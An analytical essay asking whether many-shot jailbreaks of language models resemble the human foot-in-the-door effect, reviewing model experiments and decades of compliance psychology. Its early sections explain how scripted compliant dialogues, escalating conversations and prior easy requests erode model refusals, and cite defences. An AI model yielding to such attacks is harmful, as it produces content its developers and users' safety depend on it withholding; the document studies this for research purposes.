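# Foot-in-the-door and many-shot jailbreaks: does earlier compliance make a language model less likely to refuse?

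## The two findings and the question that joins them

The foot-in-the-door effect is a finding from social psychology that people who grant a small request become more likely to grant a larger one later. Its best-known example comes from Freedman and Fraser (1966), *Compliance without pressure*, in which a householder signs a petition and later accepts a large sign on the front lawn. Many-shot jailbreaking is a finding about large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. To jailbreak a model is to get it past the limits that its developer trained into it. A model that refuses a harmful question asked alone will often answer it at the end of a long text in which an assistant answers hundreds of questions of the same kind. In both cases, something that looks like earlier agreement comes before later agreement, so one explanation might cover both. Whether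 it does depends on how language models work, and some of that has no parallel in people.

### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that developers set by training. In the first phase, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers get an assistant from this predictor. They format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", put the question in the user's turn, and have the model complete the Assistant's turn. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or parts of words, the software picks one, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get an answer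 on one run and a refusal on the next. Experimenters therefore report compliance as a percentage of runs.

The context is all the text a model reads before producing its next reply. In an ordinary chat, it holds the developer's instructions and every earlier turn on both sides. The model keeps nothing else from one turn to the next. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on Claude, tells them to send the full conversation history with each request, although a newer option lets the company store the history for them. The guide adds that programmers can write earlier assistant messages themselves. A scripted reply is an earlier assistant turn that somebody else wrote but that the model receives as its own, in the same format as a genuine reply. Its style may reveal that the model didn't write it, and a genuine reply can include blocks of the model's reasoning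 that a scripted one lacks, but the model has no separate memory of what it wrote.

Developers train a model to refuse during post-training, the second phase of training, in which they adjust the weights so that the Assistant's replies fit their preferences. They reinforce helpful and accurate replies and make harmful ones less probable. This makes the model likely to refuse a harmful request in the usual circumstances. But it does not necessarily remove what the model learned about the forbidden subject in pre-training, and in other circumstances a different reply may be more likely.

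Refusal has also become harder to count. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the newer training behind GPT-5, which penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever safe help the model can still give. As a result, replies often fall between refusal and full compliance. For this reason, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) graded replies on three levels in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used a stricter rule, counting a reply as compliance only when two judge models from other companies both labelled it so. Percentages from different experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

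### Shots and in-context learning

If a prompt lists four English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then a fifth English word alone, a language model will most likely supply the French. This is in-context learning, in which the model adjusts to patterns in the context without any change to its weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the learning that happens in training, which does change the weights. Each worked example placed before the real question is called a shot.

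Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same arrangement, but each shot is a short invented dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant complies. The method became practical when context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models (Anthropic, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, 2024). The technical paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), found that on Claude 2.0 the attack failed entirely with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256, and that the effect grew along a regular curve, a power law. The models it tested are several generations old. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduces the curve on Llama 3.1, a later but small open model.

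A model's internal state can change even when its weights are fixed. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tracks the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads the final question. As harmful shots accumulate, those numbers drift away from the region associated with refusal. The paper compares the drift to slight retraining that lasts only while the text is present. Its defence adds a single safe example at the end, which pushes the numbers in the opposite direction.

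### Three machine settings

Writers often speak of "earlier compliance" in models as if it were one thing, but experimenters have studied it in three quite different arrangements.

Anil and colleagues generated the example answers for their many-shot prompts with a different model, one with no training to avoid harm, so the target model answered none of the example questions itself. They put the question-answer pairs in random order and sent the whole dialogue as a single query. This required API access, because chat applications such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented history.

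The second arrangement is a real conversation that escalates. The user starts with a harmless request and asks for a little more each time, and the model's own replies stay in the context. Jordan cites earlier work in which such escalation succeeded 84 to 94% of the time on average. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) suggests that refusal never starts because no single turn looks harmful in isolation, so the model's internal state stays in the region associated with harmless conversation. This possible explanation has little to do with the model having agreed before.

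The smallest version of the setup has a single exchange before the request being tested. Meincke and colleagues used it to test what they call commitment, making an easier related request before the objectionable one. The model complied with the second request 83% of the time, against 47% in the control condition. Jordan used the same structure mainly to study the door-in-the-face technique, in which the first request is a large one that the model refuses. He also ran a condition in which the model first answered a harmless question on the same topic.

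### Matching the parts

In the human experiment, a person grants a small request and, after a delay, receives a large one. Some of these elements match the three machine settings better than others.

| Human experiment | Many shots in one prompt | Escalating conversation | Single earlier exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who lives through both requests | No obvious counterpart | No obvious counterpart | No obvious counterpart |
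| A small request | Missing: the examples are usually as serious as the final question | Present | Present when the first request is a milder one |
| The act of granting it | Scripted replies from another model | The model's own replies | The model's own reply |
| A delay | None | None that the model registers | None that the model registers |
| The large request | The final question | The last request | The second request |

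Only the last row is a clear match. The many-shot prompt, which people usually have in mind when they draw the comparison, lacks most of what makes the human experiment a foot-in-the-door experiment. It doesn't start with a small request, and the model that answers the final question did not write the earlier answers. It also had no chance to refuse the earlier requests, whereas a householder who is asked to sign a petition can say no.

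The delay matters because days or weeks can pass between the two requests to a householder, so any effect of the first must persist in her after the petition is gone. A model keeps no memory of its own between requests, but receives the earlier exchange in full along with the next one. A user may return to a conversation the next day, but the pause makes no difference to the model unless the text mentions the time. If the earlier exchange is deleted from the context and the weights are unchanged, the model's chance of complying returns exactly to where it began.

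At least two things could take the person's place in the comparison. One is the model itself, a fixed set of weights that serves many conversations at once and isn't changed by any of them. The other is the character whose lines the model produces. Marks and colleagues argue that it may be risky to ascribe beliefs or goals to the model but reasonable to ascribe them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel. On that view a commitment, if there is one, would belong to the character, and a scripted reply could bind it as well as a genuine one, because a character's past is whatever is written in the text. This preserves only part of the comparison, since what is committed is no longer what made the earlier decision.

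### Two questions that are easy to run together

The behavioural question is whether earlier compliance raises later compliance. Write *q* for the request that matters and *h* for a history in which an assistant has complied with something. The question is then whether

P(comply | *h*, *q*) > P(comply | *q*),

that is, whether the probability of compliance is higher with the history than without it. Models are convenient subjects for this. An experimenter cannot ask the same householder both with and without a petition behind her, and has to compare groups of people, whereas the same model can meet the same request in both conditions as often as anyone likes. Jordan put 60 requests to each of nine models ten times per condition, always in a fresh conversation.

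The answer depends on *h*. Meincke and colleagues found that compliance rose substantially after an easier objectionable request. Jordan found that it fell on all nine models tested after a harmless factual question, by 17.8 percentage points when pooled. The nine include the three that Meincke and colleagues tested, and on one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. The two experiments also had different final requests (restricted technical instructions in one, a negative opinion about an institution in the other), so the difference in results can't be attributed to the first request alone. The results still rule out the simplest version of the idea, that any earlier compliance makes later compliance more likely.

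If earlier compliance does make a model more likely to comply later, the mechanistic question is whether it does so for the same reason as in people. Similar behaviour does not settle this, as Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) show for consumer choice in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* They asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a premium one, and varied a cue that presented the purchase either as a treat or as a practical errand. Every model chose the premium product more often when it was a treat, as people do. The theory they tested on the models explains the human shift by a change in attention, which gives quality more weight and price less when the purchase is a treat. They could measure those weights in ten of the models, and both moved as the theory predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. The models therefore made human-like choices mostly without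 the process thought to produce them in people, though the study assumes that the theory is right about humans and does not test it.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the point in general terms and also warns that when wording alone conveys the thing under study, a model that is merely sensitive to wording can reproduce the human pattern without representing what the wording stands for. The warning applies here because, for a chat model, the earlier compliance is only wording.

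### Three accounts of the machine effect

On the first account, commitment, a model that has gone along with one request answers the next consistently, as people do when they have taken a position. The second account is inference from the transcript, which Bigelow and colleagues put in statistical form. They treat each shot as evidence about the model's role, meaning the sort of speaker its replies portray. With enough evidence, a speaker who answers anything becomes more probable than a careful assistant. The third account is context length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that refusal weakens in very long contexts whatever they contain, even harmless questions or meaningless filler.

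The first two accounts, commitment and inference from the transcript, overlap. Meincke and colleagues think the effect most likely arises because models learned from human writing that people follow through on what they have begun, and a model that has learned this pattern could also infer from a transcript what its speaker will do next. If the effect is the model's own commitment, it should shrink when the earlier answers visibly belong to somebody else, whereas an effect based on inference can persist as long as the answers are still evidence about the next speaker. The length account predicts little change if harmless shots of equal length replace the harmful ones, while the other two predict that most of the effect should disappear.

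## Foot-in-the-door experiments in people

Freedman and Fraser ran two experiments in Palo Alto, California. The second, which used the lawn sign, has become the textbook example. The first is more useful here because it separates agreeing to a favour from doing it.

### The household inventory

A man who said he represented the California Consumers' Group called women picked at random from the telephone directory. In the performance group, he asked whether they would answer some questions about household soaps, then asked those who agreed eight questions. In the agree-only group, he asked the same favour but told those who agreed that he was just lining up respondents and would call if he needed them. In the familiarisation group, he described the organisation and its survey and asked for nothing.

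Three days later, the experimenters called all three groups again and a control group for the first time. They now made a large request, asking to send five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify the household products.

| Earlier contact | Women in the group | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: agreed and answered the questions | 36 | 52.8% |
| Agree-only: agreed but heard no questions | 36 | 33.3% |
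| Familiarisation: heard about the organisation | 36 | 27.8% |
| None (control) | 36 | 22.2% |

Eight women in the control group agreed to the larger request, compared with ten in the familiarisation group, so having heard of the organisation explains little here. Of the women who had agreed to the survey without taking it, twelve did so, but chance often produces a difference of four in groups this small. Nineteen of those who had answered the questions did so, eleven more than in the control group, which would rarely happen by chance.

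The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who have done a small favour, but weak evidence about people who have only promised one. The difference between those two groups, seven women, is itself borderline. The performance group is the relevant comparison for language models, because a model that complies with a request agrees to it and carries it out in the same reply.

### The lawn sign

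For the second experiment, the researchers went door to door with one of four small requests. They asked people either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person, who did not know what the household had heard before, asked to put up a very large, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard. The sign would stay up for seven to ten days and hide much of the house.

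| Subject of the first request | Small sign first | Petition first |
|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 76.0% | 47.8% |
| Keeping California beautiful | 47.6% | 47.4% |

In the control group, which had received no earlier visit, 16.7% agreed to the large sign. The 47.4% result is more surprising than the better-known 76.0%. Residents in the 47.4% group had been asked to sign a petition on an unrelated matter, and two weeks later they were nearly three times as likely as the controls to accept an ugly road-safety sign from a stranger. If the result is sound, the effect does not depend on the two requests sharing a subject, task or requester, although it is stronger when both subject and task match.

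The analysis covers only 112 people in five groups, so a few different answers would change any of the percentages a lot. Freedman and Fraser also randomised whole blocks of houses instead of single homes. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so 112 people on a few blocks provide less independent evidence than 112 people scattered across a city.

### Why the refusers stay in the count

Both experiments count everyone who received the first request, including people who refused it. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, an article for psychology teachers, points this out because the usual account of the technique says it depends on agreement to the first request. In the telephone experiment, about two thirds of the women in the performance and agree-only groups agreed to answer questions, and none of the women who refused accepted the visit later. For the lawn-sign experiment,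 Freedman and Fraser reported that the four groups did not differ much in how many people agreed to the first request, but gave no figure.

The performance group's result should include the women who refused the survey. Only chance then decides who belongs to which group, so the difference between the groups can be attributed to the first request. About 24 of the 36 women in the performance group agreed to the survey, and 19 of them (79%) accepted the visit. Comparing that 79% with the control group's 22% would be misleading, because the control group includes women who would turn down any caller, and dropping the refusers removes those women from the performance group. Part of the difference would then come from comparing obliging people with people in general.

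The published figures therefore measure the effect of being asked, which is smaller than the effect of having agreed. Estimating the effect of having agreed requires assuming that the first call made no difference to the women who refused it. In that case, the whole gap of 30.6 points arose among the two thirds who agreed, and the first request raised acceptance among them by about 46 points, from roughly 33% to 79%. The assumption may be wrong, since experiments on the door-in-the-face technique suggest that refusing one request can affect the response to the next.

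Experiments on models can have the same problem. A researcher might give a model an easy request, keep only the conversations in which it complied, and compare these with fresh conversations. The selection alone could raise the compliance rate in the kept conversations. Scripted histories avoid this problem because none of them has to be dropped.

### How large the effect is across studies

*Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) combined 120 experimental groups and found a weak effect on average. Nearly half of the groups showed no effect or a reversed one. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) found that even under the best conditions, the average correlation between receiving a first request and granting the second was only *r* = 0.17.

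A correlation of this kind converts easily into percentages. If the two groups are of equal size and a share *p* of all the people in them complies, then

difference in compliance = 2*r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

If half of all participants comply, *r* = 0.17 means a difference of 17 percentage points, with 41.5% complying without the first request and 58.5% with it. If only a quarter comply, the difference is slightly under 15 points, or about 18% against 32%. Using the formula in reverse gives an *r* of about 0.32 for the performance group against the controls in the telephone experiment, and about 0.59 for the matching small sign in the second experiment. The best-known demonstration of the effect is therefore more than three times as strong as the average that Dillard and colleagues found. A researcher with 30 people per group will often miss an effect of average size, which may account for some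 of the null results in Beaman's collection.

Dillard and colleagues also found that the effect required a prosocial topic, meaning a request to help someone or support a good cause. It depended on whether an incentive was offered with the first request, but not on the delay between the requests. The effect showed no relation to the effort that the first request took. This was hard to reconcile with self-perception theory, then the leading explanation, because people should infer more about themselves from a demanding favour than from a trivial one. In a 1999 meta-analysis, however, Burger concluded that larger first requests work better.

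The most recent synthesis is by Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*. They collected experiments in which people first do, recall or imagine something good or bad and then get an opportunity to act well or badly. These included 37 foot-in-the-door comparisons with prosocial requests, dating from 1972 to 2018. On average, the technique increased helping by 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.59. If about half of people comply overall, that is roughly 60% compliance with the technique and 40% without it, a slightly larger effect than the 1984 estimate.

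Ferguson and colleagues checked for missing null results in three ways, and two of the checks found no sign of them. The third, a statistical model of which results get published, suggested publication bias, although its corrected estimate was marginally larger than the original. They conclude that the true effect may be smaller than their average. The experiments were small, with a median of 74 participants, and the unpublished results that other researchers sent in included no foot-in-the-door studies.

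Ferguson and colleagues also looked at the many experiments outside the foot-in-the-door tradition that begin with a good deed and then measure helpfulness. The average effect in those was practically zero, so good behaviour does not seem to carry over in general. They suggest two possible reasons why foot-in-the-door experiments do show an effect, neither of which they could test: both acts are a form of helping, and the second request is larger than the first. A third possibility is that researchers who were looking for consistency did not publish contrary results.

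Direct repetitions of the original work are rare. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) reports replications of the household inventory experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Overall compliance had also dropped by 2013. This makes the failure harder to interpret, because a preliminary request can't do much to raise compliance with a request that hardly anyone would consider, and few people today would let half a dozen unknown men search their cupboards after a phone call. The results are better evidence about this particular request than about the technique, but they do show that the effect depends on circumstances.

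The foot-in-the-door effect seems to depend partly on people's motives. Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues had people wear a badge or write a slogan for blood donation and then measured their support for the cause. The small act generally increased later support when the experimenters had brought prosocial motives to mind, but it made no difference or reduced support when they had encouraged people to think about the impression they were making.

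### The same person asking again at once

Freedman and Fraser left days or weeks between their requests, whereas the user of a chat model asks again at once. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) tested whether the delay matters in people. Participants who had agreed to a small request received a larger one immediately or two days later, from the same person or someone else. When the same person asked again immediately, they agreed less often than a control group that heard only the large request. In the other three combinations, they agreed more often than the control group.

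Chartrand and colleagues found that the technique backfired when the same person made the second request immediately after the first. The lack of delay alone cannot explain this, since the earlier agreement still increased compliance when a different person asked immediately. Of the human experiments, the one that backfired most resembles an escalating conversation, so a model that becomes more compliant in such a conversation would depart from the human pattern they found.

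The reversal may not be general. Ferguson and colleagues compared studies in which both acts had the same audience with studies in which the audience changed, and found no reliable difference, though most of those studies were not foot-in-the-door experiments. *Repeating "Yes" in a First Request and Compliance with a Later Request* (Guéguen, Joule and colleagues, 2013) reports a direct counterexample. A young woman stopped men in the street in Brittany, asked them to take part in a short survey, and then immediately asked them to take home a 45-question survey on eating habits and post it back. Compliance with the larger request rose steeply, though the request was perhaps mild enough that the men did not feel exploited.

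### More than one preliminary request

Nearly all the human experiments use only one small request before the large one, unlike many-shot prompts, which contain many examples of compliance. The exceptions are the closest this literature has to evidence on how the number of earlier requests changes the effect.

Goldman, Creason and McCall (1981), in *Compliance Employing a Two-Feet-in-the-Door Procedure*, put an intermediate request between the small one and the large one. People who received both preliminary requests granted the final request more often than people who received only the small one. Later experimenters used two preliminary requests to persuade students to stop smoking for 24 hours. A single small request led more students to say they would stop, but only two requests significantly increased the number who did. *Binding communication applied at recycling* describes a French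 study that compared one preliminary act with two and also varied how committing the two were. Six weeks later, the effect on self-reported household recycling was greater after the repeated and more committing acts.

The experiment in Brittany used more preliminary steps, but these were answers to questions instead of agreements to requests. It had three groups of 30 men. One group was asked eight survey questions that nearly everybody answers with "yes", such as whether they had ever assembled a storage unit. Another was asked eight that nearly everybody answers with "no", such as whether they had ever installed a solar water heater. The third, the control group, heard only the final request. In the "yes" group, 83.3% agreed to take the long survey home, compared with 60% in the "no" group and 30% in the control group.

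Most of the increase, 30 of the 53 percentage points, appears in men who had said "no" eight times. They had still agreed to answer the survey, so Guéguen and colleagues regard this increase as the ordinary foot-in-the-door effect. Answering "yes" repeatedly added the other 23 points, a difference of seven men that is barely statistically significant. The woman who asked for the final favour had also read out the questions, so she knew which group each man was in and may have asked some of them more warmly than others. The total effect, about *r* = 0.47, is far above the average for the technique, but each group had only 30 people, so the result needs repeating before it is strong evidence.

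Answering yes to a question about a storage unit does not commit anyone to anything. If the extra effect is real, repeating an affirmative answer would therefore explain some of the later compliance. This is relevant to models because a prompt full of compliant answers also contains a lot of repetition.

These studies suggest that two preliminary steps increase compliance more than one does. They can't show how compliance changes as the number of earlier requests grows. That would require making the same request after one, two, four, eight and more earlier ones, with enough people at each level to tell the results apart. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would be difficult because people tire, get annoyed or guess the purpose long before the hundredth favour. Any claim that the foot-in-the-door and many-shot effects grow in the same way therefore lacks human data to compare with the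 curve that Anil and colleagues measured.

### Small steps towards harm

The foot-in-the-door studies in Ferguson's collection all end with a request for something good, so none of them measures whether a small favour leads people to do something they think is wrong. Dillard's review suggests that the technique doesn't work at all outside good causes. Evidence about the human counterpart of a jailbreak has to come from experiments with a different purpose.

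The most famous experiment is in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963). Forty men believed they were helping with research on memory. The experimenter told each man to give another volunteer, who was really an actor, an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to make each shock stronger than the last. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, but the actor received no real shocks. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 men continued to 450.

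Most accounts explain this by the experimenter's authority. Gilbert (1981), in *Another Look at the Milgram Obedience Studies*, pointed to the gradual increase in the shocks. The first are trivial, and each later one is only slightly worse than the one before. Someone who wants to stop at 300 volts has to explain to himself why 285 was acceptable, and the procedure never provides an obvious place to stop. On this reading, the experiment is a foot-in-the-door procedure in which the same person makes up to 29 preliminary demands without a pause.

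The proper test would order some participants to begin at a high voltage. If Gilbert is right, most of them should refuse. None of Milgram's published variations did this, so the effect of the gradual increase is an inference from the design. Another finding limits how much the gradual increase can explain. In a variation that Milgram described in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, participants chose the level of each shock, and 38 out of 40 never went above 150 volts. Giving weak shocks does not by itself lead people to give strong ones, and somebody has to keep asking them to increase the voltage.

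Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed eight of the variations and found that refusals were most likely at 150 volts, when the actor in those versions first demanded to be let go. The series therefore did contain a natural stopping point, and many people used it. This is compatible with Gilbert's argument, since the demand interrupts an otherwise smooth progression, but it means that small steps keep people complying only as long as nothing marks one step as different in kind.

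Burger, who co-wrote the experiment on asking twice, repeated Milgram's procedure in 2009 and ended every session at the 150-volt point. According to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants' sense of responsibility played a key part in whether they were willing to continue, but voicing concern for the actor did not predict it. Participants who asked were told that the experimenter was responsible for any harm. The experimenter's verbal prods had so little effect that Burger's team questioned whether the study is about obedience. This makes the stepwise procedure a more plausible explanation for why participants continued, but it does the same for several others, such as trust in the scientist.

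*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies in which people had opportunities to cheat over several rounds of a task. Participants whose temptations grew gradually behaved worse than those who met a large temptation abruptly. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people talk themselves out of seeing an act as wrong. The effect was weaker when they had put participants in a cautious frame of mind. Unlike Milgram's design, this one compares gradual with sudden temptation. But nobody asked the participants to cheat, and the harm was the loss of a small sum of the experimenters' money.

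The other half of Ferguson's review, however, pools 132 comparisons, with 14,443 participants, that start from a bad act. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable evidence that wrongdoing made further wrongdoing more likely under any of the conditions they examined. When the next opportunity was to do something good, people who had first behaved badly did more of it than the controls, by 0.27 standard deviations, as though to make up for what they had done.

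The two sets of results may be compatible. Most experiments of the kind Ferguson and colleagues reviewed involve one bad act, often only remembered or imagined, followed by a separate occasion that gives the person a chance to reflect. Milgram's participants and those of Welsh and colleagues went through an unbroken series of similar acts, each slightly worse than the last. If this difference explains the results, a single lapse tends to make people compensate, and it takes a continuous, gradual sequence to lead them to behave worse.

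## Why small commitments work on people

Freedman and Fraser guessed that someone who has granted a small favour may start to see himself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing", who helps strangers and supports good causes. This could explain their oddest result, that signing a petition to keep California beautiful made residents readier to accept a road-safety sign, although the two requests have different subjects.

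Psychologists have since developed this guess into a theory and proposed two competing ones. The theories differ on whether doing the first favour leaves a person with a belief about themselves, an obligation, or an uncomfortable conflict.

### Reading one's own behaviour

The psychologist Daryl Bem published self-perception theory in 1967 and gave a fuller version in 1972. He argued that people often can't observe their own attitudes directly, so they infer them from their behavior and its circumstances, much as an outside observer would. Someone who sees a man eat brown bread every day concludes that he likes it, and the man may reason the same way when asked whether he does.

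In the household inventory experiment, a woman answers eight questions about soap for a stranger on the telephone. Money or pressure would explain why she answered, but he used neither, so according to the theory she concludes that she is a helpful sort of person. When he asks three days later to send a team through her cupboards, she is more likely to agree because doing so fits her picture of herself. This explanation doesn't require her to feel bad about anything or care what the caller thinks of her.

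Bem and a colleague added another limit, in a passage quoted by Greenwald (1975). They wrote that people infer attitudes from behaviour only to the extent that "information from internal cues is weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". For example, a woman who already knows that she hates surveys would infer little about her attitude from having answered one.

Bem's evidence that actors reason like observers came from an experiment about lying. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students do dull tasks for an hour, then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who received $20. Bem described the situation to people who had not taken part and asked them what the student really thought. They also guessed that the student who received $1 enjoyed the tasks more, since $20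 is reason enough to lie and a student who praises the tasks for $1 may mean it.

However, Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that the match between actor and observer depends on attention. Observers who concentrated on the actor explained his behaviour by his own motives, as people explain their own behaviour when they are thinking about themselves. Observers who concentrated on the situation gave outside reasons, as actors do when they are focused on their surroundings. This suggests that a person could do a favour and draw no conclusion from it because her mind was on something else.

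### Discomfort

Leon Festinger's own explanation for the $1 result was cognitive dissonance. His theory holds that people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs conflict, or when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs, and that they change something to relieve it. A student who knows that he was bored and that he told somebody otherwise for $1 can't take the statement back, but he can decide that the tasks weren't so dull. A student paid $20 has less need to, because the money justifies what he said.

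Both theories predict the result, so it is not evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ when something reminds the person of his original opinion before he is asked for his current one. Dissonance theorists expect a larger change of opinion, because the reminder sharpens the conflict. Bem's theory predicts a smaller change, because a person with this kind of internal cue does not need to infer his opinion from his behaviour. Greenwald, who compared these two predictions, doubted that experiments of this type could settle the dispute.

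There is separate evidence that the discomfort is real. Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the Pill*, gave students an inert pill and had them write an essay against their own opinion. Students who believed the pill would make them tense hardly changed their minds, apparently because they blamed the pill for the tension they felt. That tension plays no part in a theory that people calmly infer their opinions from their own behavior.

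Dissonance explains the first step of the lawn sign study poorly. Nearly everyone favours safe driving, so displaying a three-inch sign that supports it creates no conflict. Discomfort could arise later, when a resident who has displayed the small sign thinks about refusing the large one. Dissonance fits Milgram's procedure better. A man who has just given a shock that he thinks is wrong feels a conflict, and he can relieve it by deciding that the shocks are acceptable, which makes the next one easier to give. For harmful requests, dissonance therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of the foot-in-the-door technique.

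### Keeping to a position

Robert Cialdini argues in *Influence* that people who have committed themselves to a position feel pressure from themselves and from others to act in line with it. The pressure is greatest if the commitment was active, public, effortful and freely chosen.

The principle's two terms, commitment and consistency, have separate meanings. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) define consistency as acting in accordance with one's own beliefs, earlier actions, statements, self-concept and public image. They use an older definition of commitment, the "pledging or binding of the individual to behavioral acts". A person who has made a commitment shows consistency by later acting in line with it.

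Small commitments work in large part because people care about their reputation. According to *The gentle science of persuasion, part four* (2007), an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Cialdini's university, people keep public promises because they do not want others to think them dishonest or erratic.

A householder can therefore keep her word without thinking herself any more helpful than before, and even while wishing she had never given it. Self-perception theory can't explain this, because her view of herself hasn't changed. Dissonance theory might, if breaking her word would make her uncomfortable. Cialdini's account doesn't require that discomfort. She may keep her word simply because she wants others to trust her, or because she would rather not reopen a question she has settled.

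In practice the two accounts overlap and are hard to separate. In *Social Influence*, a review of research on compliance and conformity, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) treat self-perception as one way the desire for consistency affects behaviour. In one of their examples, Cioffi and Garner (1996) asked people to volunteer for an AIDS awareness project using a form on which some marked their decision actively and others passively. Those who had actively agreed were more likely to turn up. They were also more likely to attribute their decision to their own traits and attitudes, as Bem would have predicted.

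The low-ball technique gives cleaner evidence for the role of commitment. A car dealer, for example, gets a customer to accept a good price and then raises it. Burger and Cornelius (2003) found that the technique increased compliance when people had first committed themselves publicly. When the requester did not seek a public commitment before revealing the true terms, compliance fell. Self-image alone does not easily explain this, since a customer who has privately decided to buy knows as much about her own wishes as one who has said so aloud. But the technique involves a single request whose terms change, so the result may not carry over to two separate favours.

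The desire for consistency also varies between countries. Cialdini and Goldstein describe a comparison in which people's own earlier responses to similar requests influenced their decisions more in the United States than in Poland. Most of the difference came from how individualistic each participant was. Most compliance research used North Americans, so it may overstate how much consistency matters to people in general.

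### An easy first request and an impossible one

If agreeing to a request makes people see themselves as helpful, refusing one should make them see themselves as unhelpful. Snyder and Cunningham tested both effects in *To comply or not comply* (1975). They asked 30 people to answer eight questions in a telephone survey, a request almost anyone would accept, and asked 32 others to answer 50, which almost everyone would refuse. A different public service organisation then asked both groups, and a control group that had received no earlier request, to answer 30 questions. Of the people who had first received the small request, 51.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of the control group and 21.9% of those who had first received the large request.

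The three rates fall in the order self-perception theory predicts, but the groups were small. The 51.9% rate matches 14 people out of 27 but no whole number out of 30, so the analysis seems to have left out three people from the small-request group. Counting those three as refusals would lower the rate to 46.7%. The 30-point difference between the two experimental groups is unlikely to be chance, but neither group differs reliably from the control group unless the control group was much larger than the others.

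The reasoning also has a problem. On Bem's account, people can draw conclusions about themselves from an act only when nothing outside them explains it. Here the size of the request explains it, since practically everyone agrees to eight questions and practically everyone refuses fifty, so neither answer is much evidence of anyone's character. The prediction holds only if participants did not realise how other people would respond. Perhaps they didn't, because they were on the telephone with nobody to compare themselves to.

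The low rate after a refusal can mostly be reconciled with the door-in-the-face technique, which relies on a first refusal to make people more willing. Psychologists usually explain the technique as reciprocal concession. When a requester comes down from a large request to a smaller one, the other person feels obliged to give way in return. Cialdini and Goldstein report that the technique stops working when a different person makes the second request, and that it weakens with delay. Snyder and Cunningham's second request came from another organisation, which had made no concession to return.

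Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) examined a competing explanation, perceptual contrast, in which the second request seems small compared with the first. If contrast were enough, a thirty-question survey should have seemed short after a fifty-question one, no matter who was asking. The low compliance in Snyder and Cunningham's experiment suggests that contrast isn't enough, although the two surveys may have been too similar in length, or the calls too far apart, for people to notice a contrast.

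### Paying for the first favour

Bem's clause about outside reasons is easy to test because an experimenter can supply such a reason. *People in a freezer* (Dolinski, 2009) describes two experiments that did this. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) paid people for granting the first request, which made the technique less effective. In DeJong and Musilli (1982), the first request came from a disabled person, whom most people feel they ought to help, and the effect was also smaller. Dillard and colleagues found across studies that the effect depends on incentives, which is consistent with these results.

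DeJong reviewed the case for self-perception in 1979, in *An Examination of Self-Perception Mediation of the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*. Nearly all the evidence was then indirect. Researchers changed something that should affect participants' self-image, then counted how many complied. Few asked participants how they saw themselves between those two steps.

In Burger and Caldwell's (2003) *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, the experimenter left the room on a pretext, and a confederate posing as another participant asked the real one to sign a petition supporting the homeless. Some participants received $1 for signing, and others were told they were helpful people. The experimenter then returned with questionnaires, one of which measured how altruistic participants thought they were. Two days later, someone else phoned and asked them to work on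 a canned food drive.

Participants who were paid a dollar for signing rated themselves as less altruistic than those who signed without pay, and fewer of them agreed to help with the food drive. Participants who were told they were helpful rated themselves as more altruistic than those who were not, and more of them volunteered. Burger and Caldwell also used a mediation analysis to test whether the change in self-image accounted for the change in helping, and concluded that it did.

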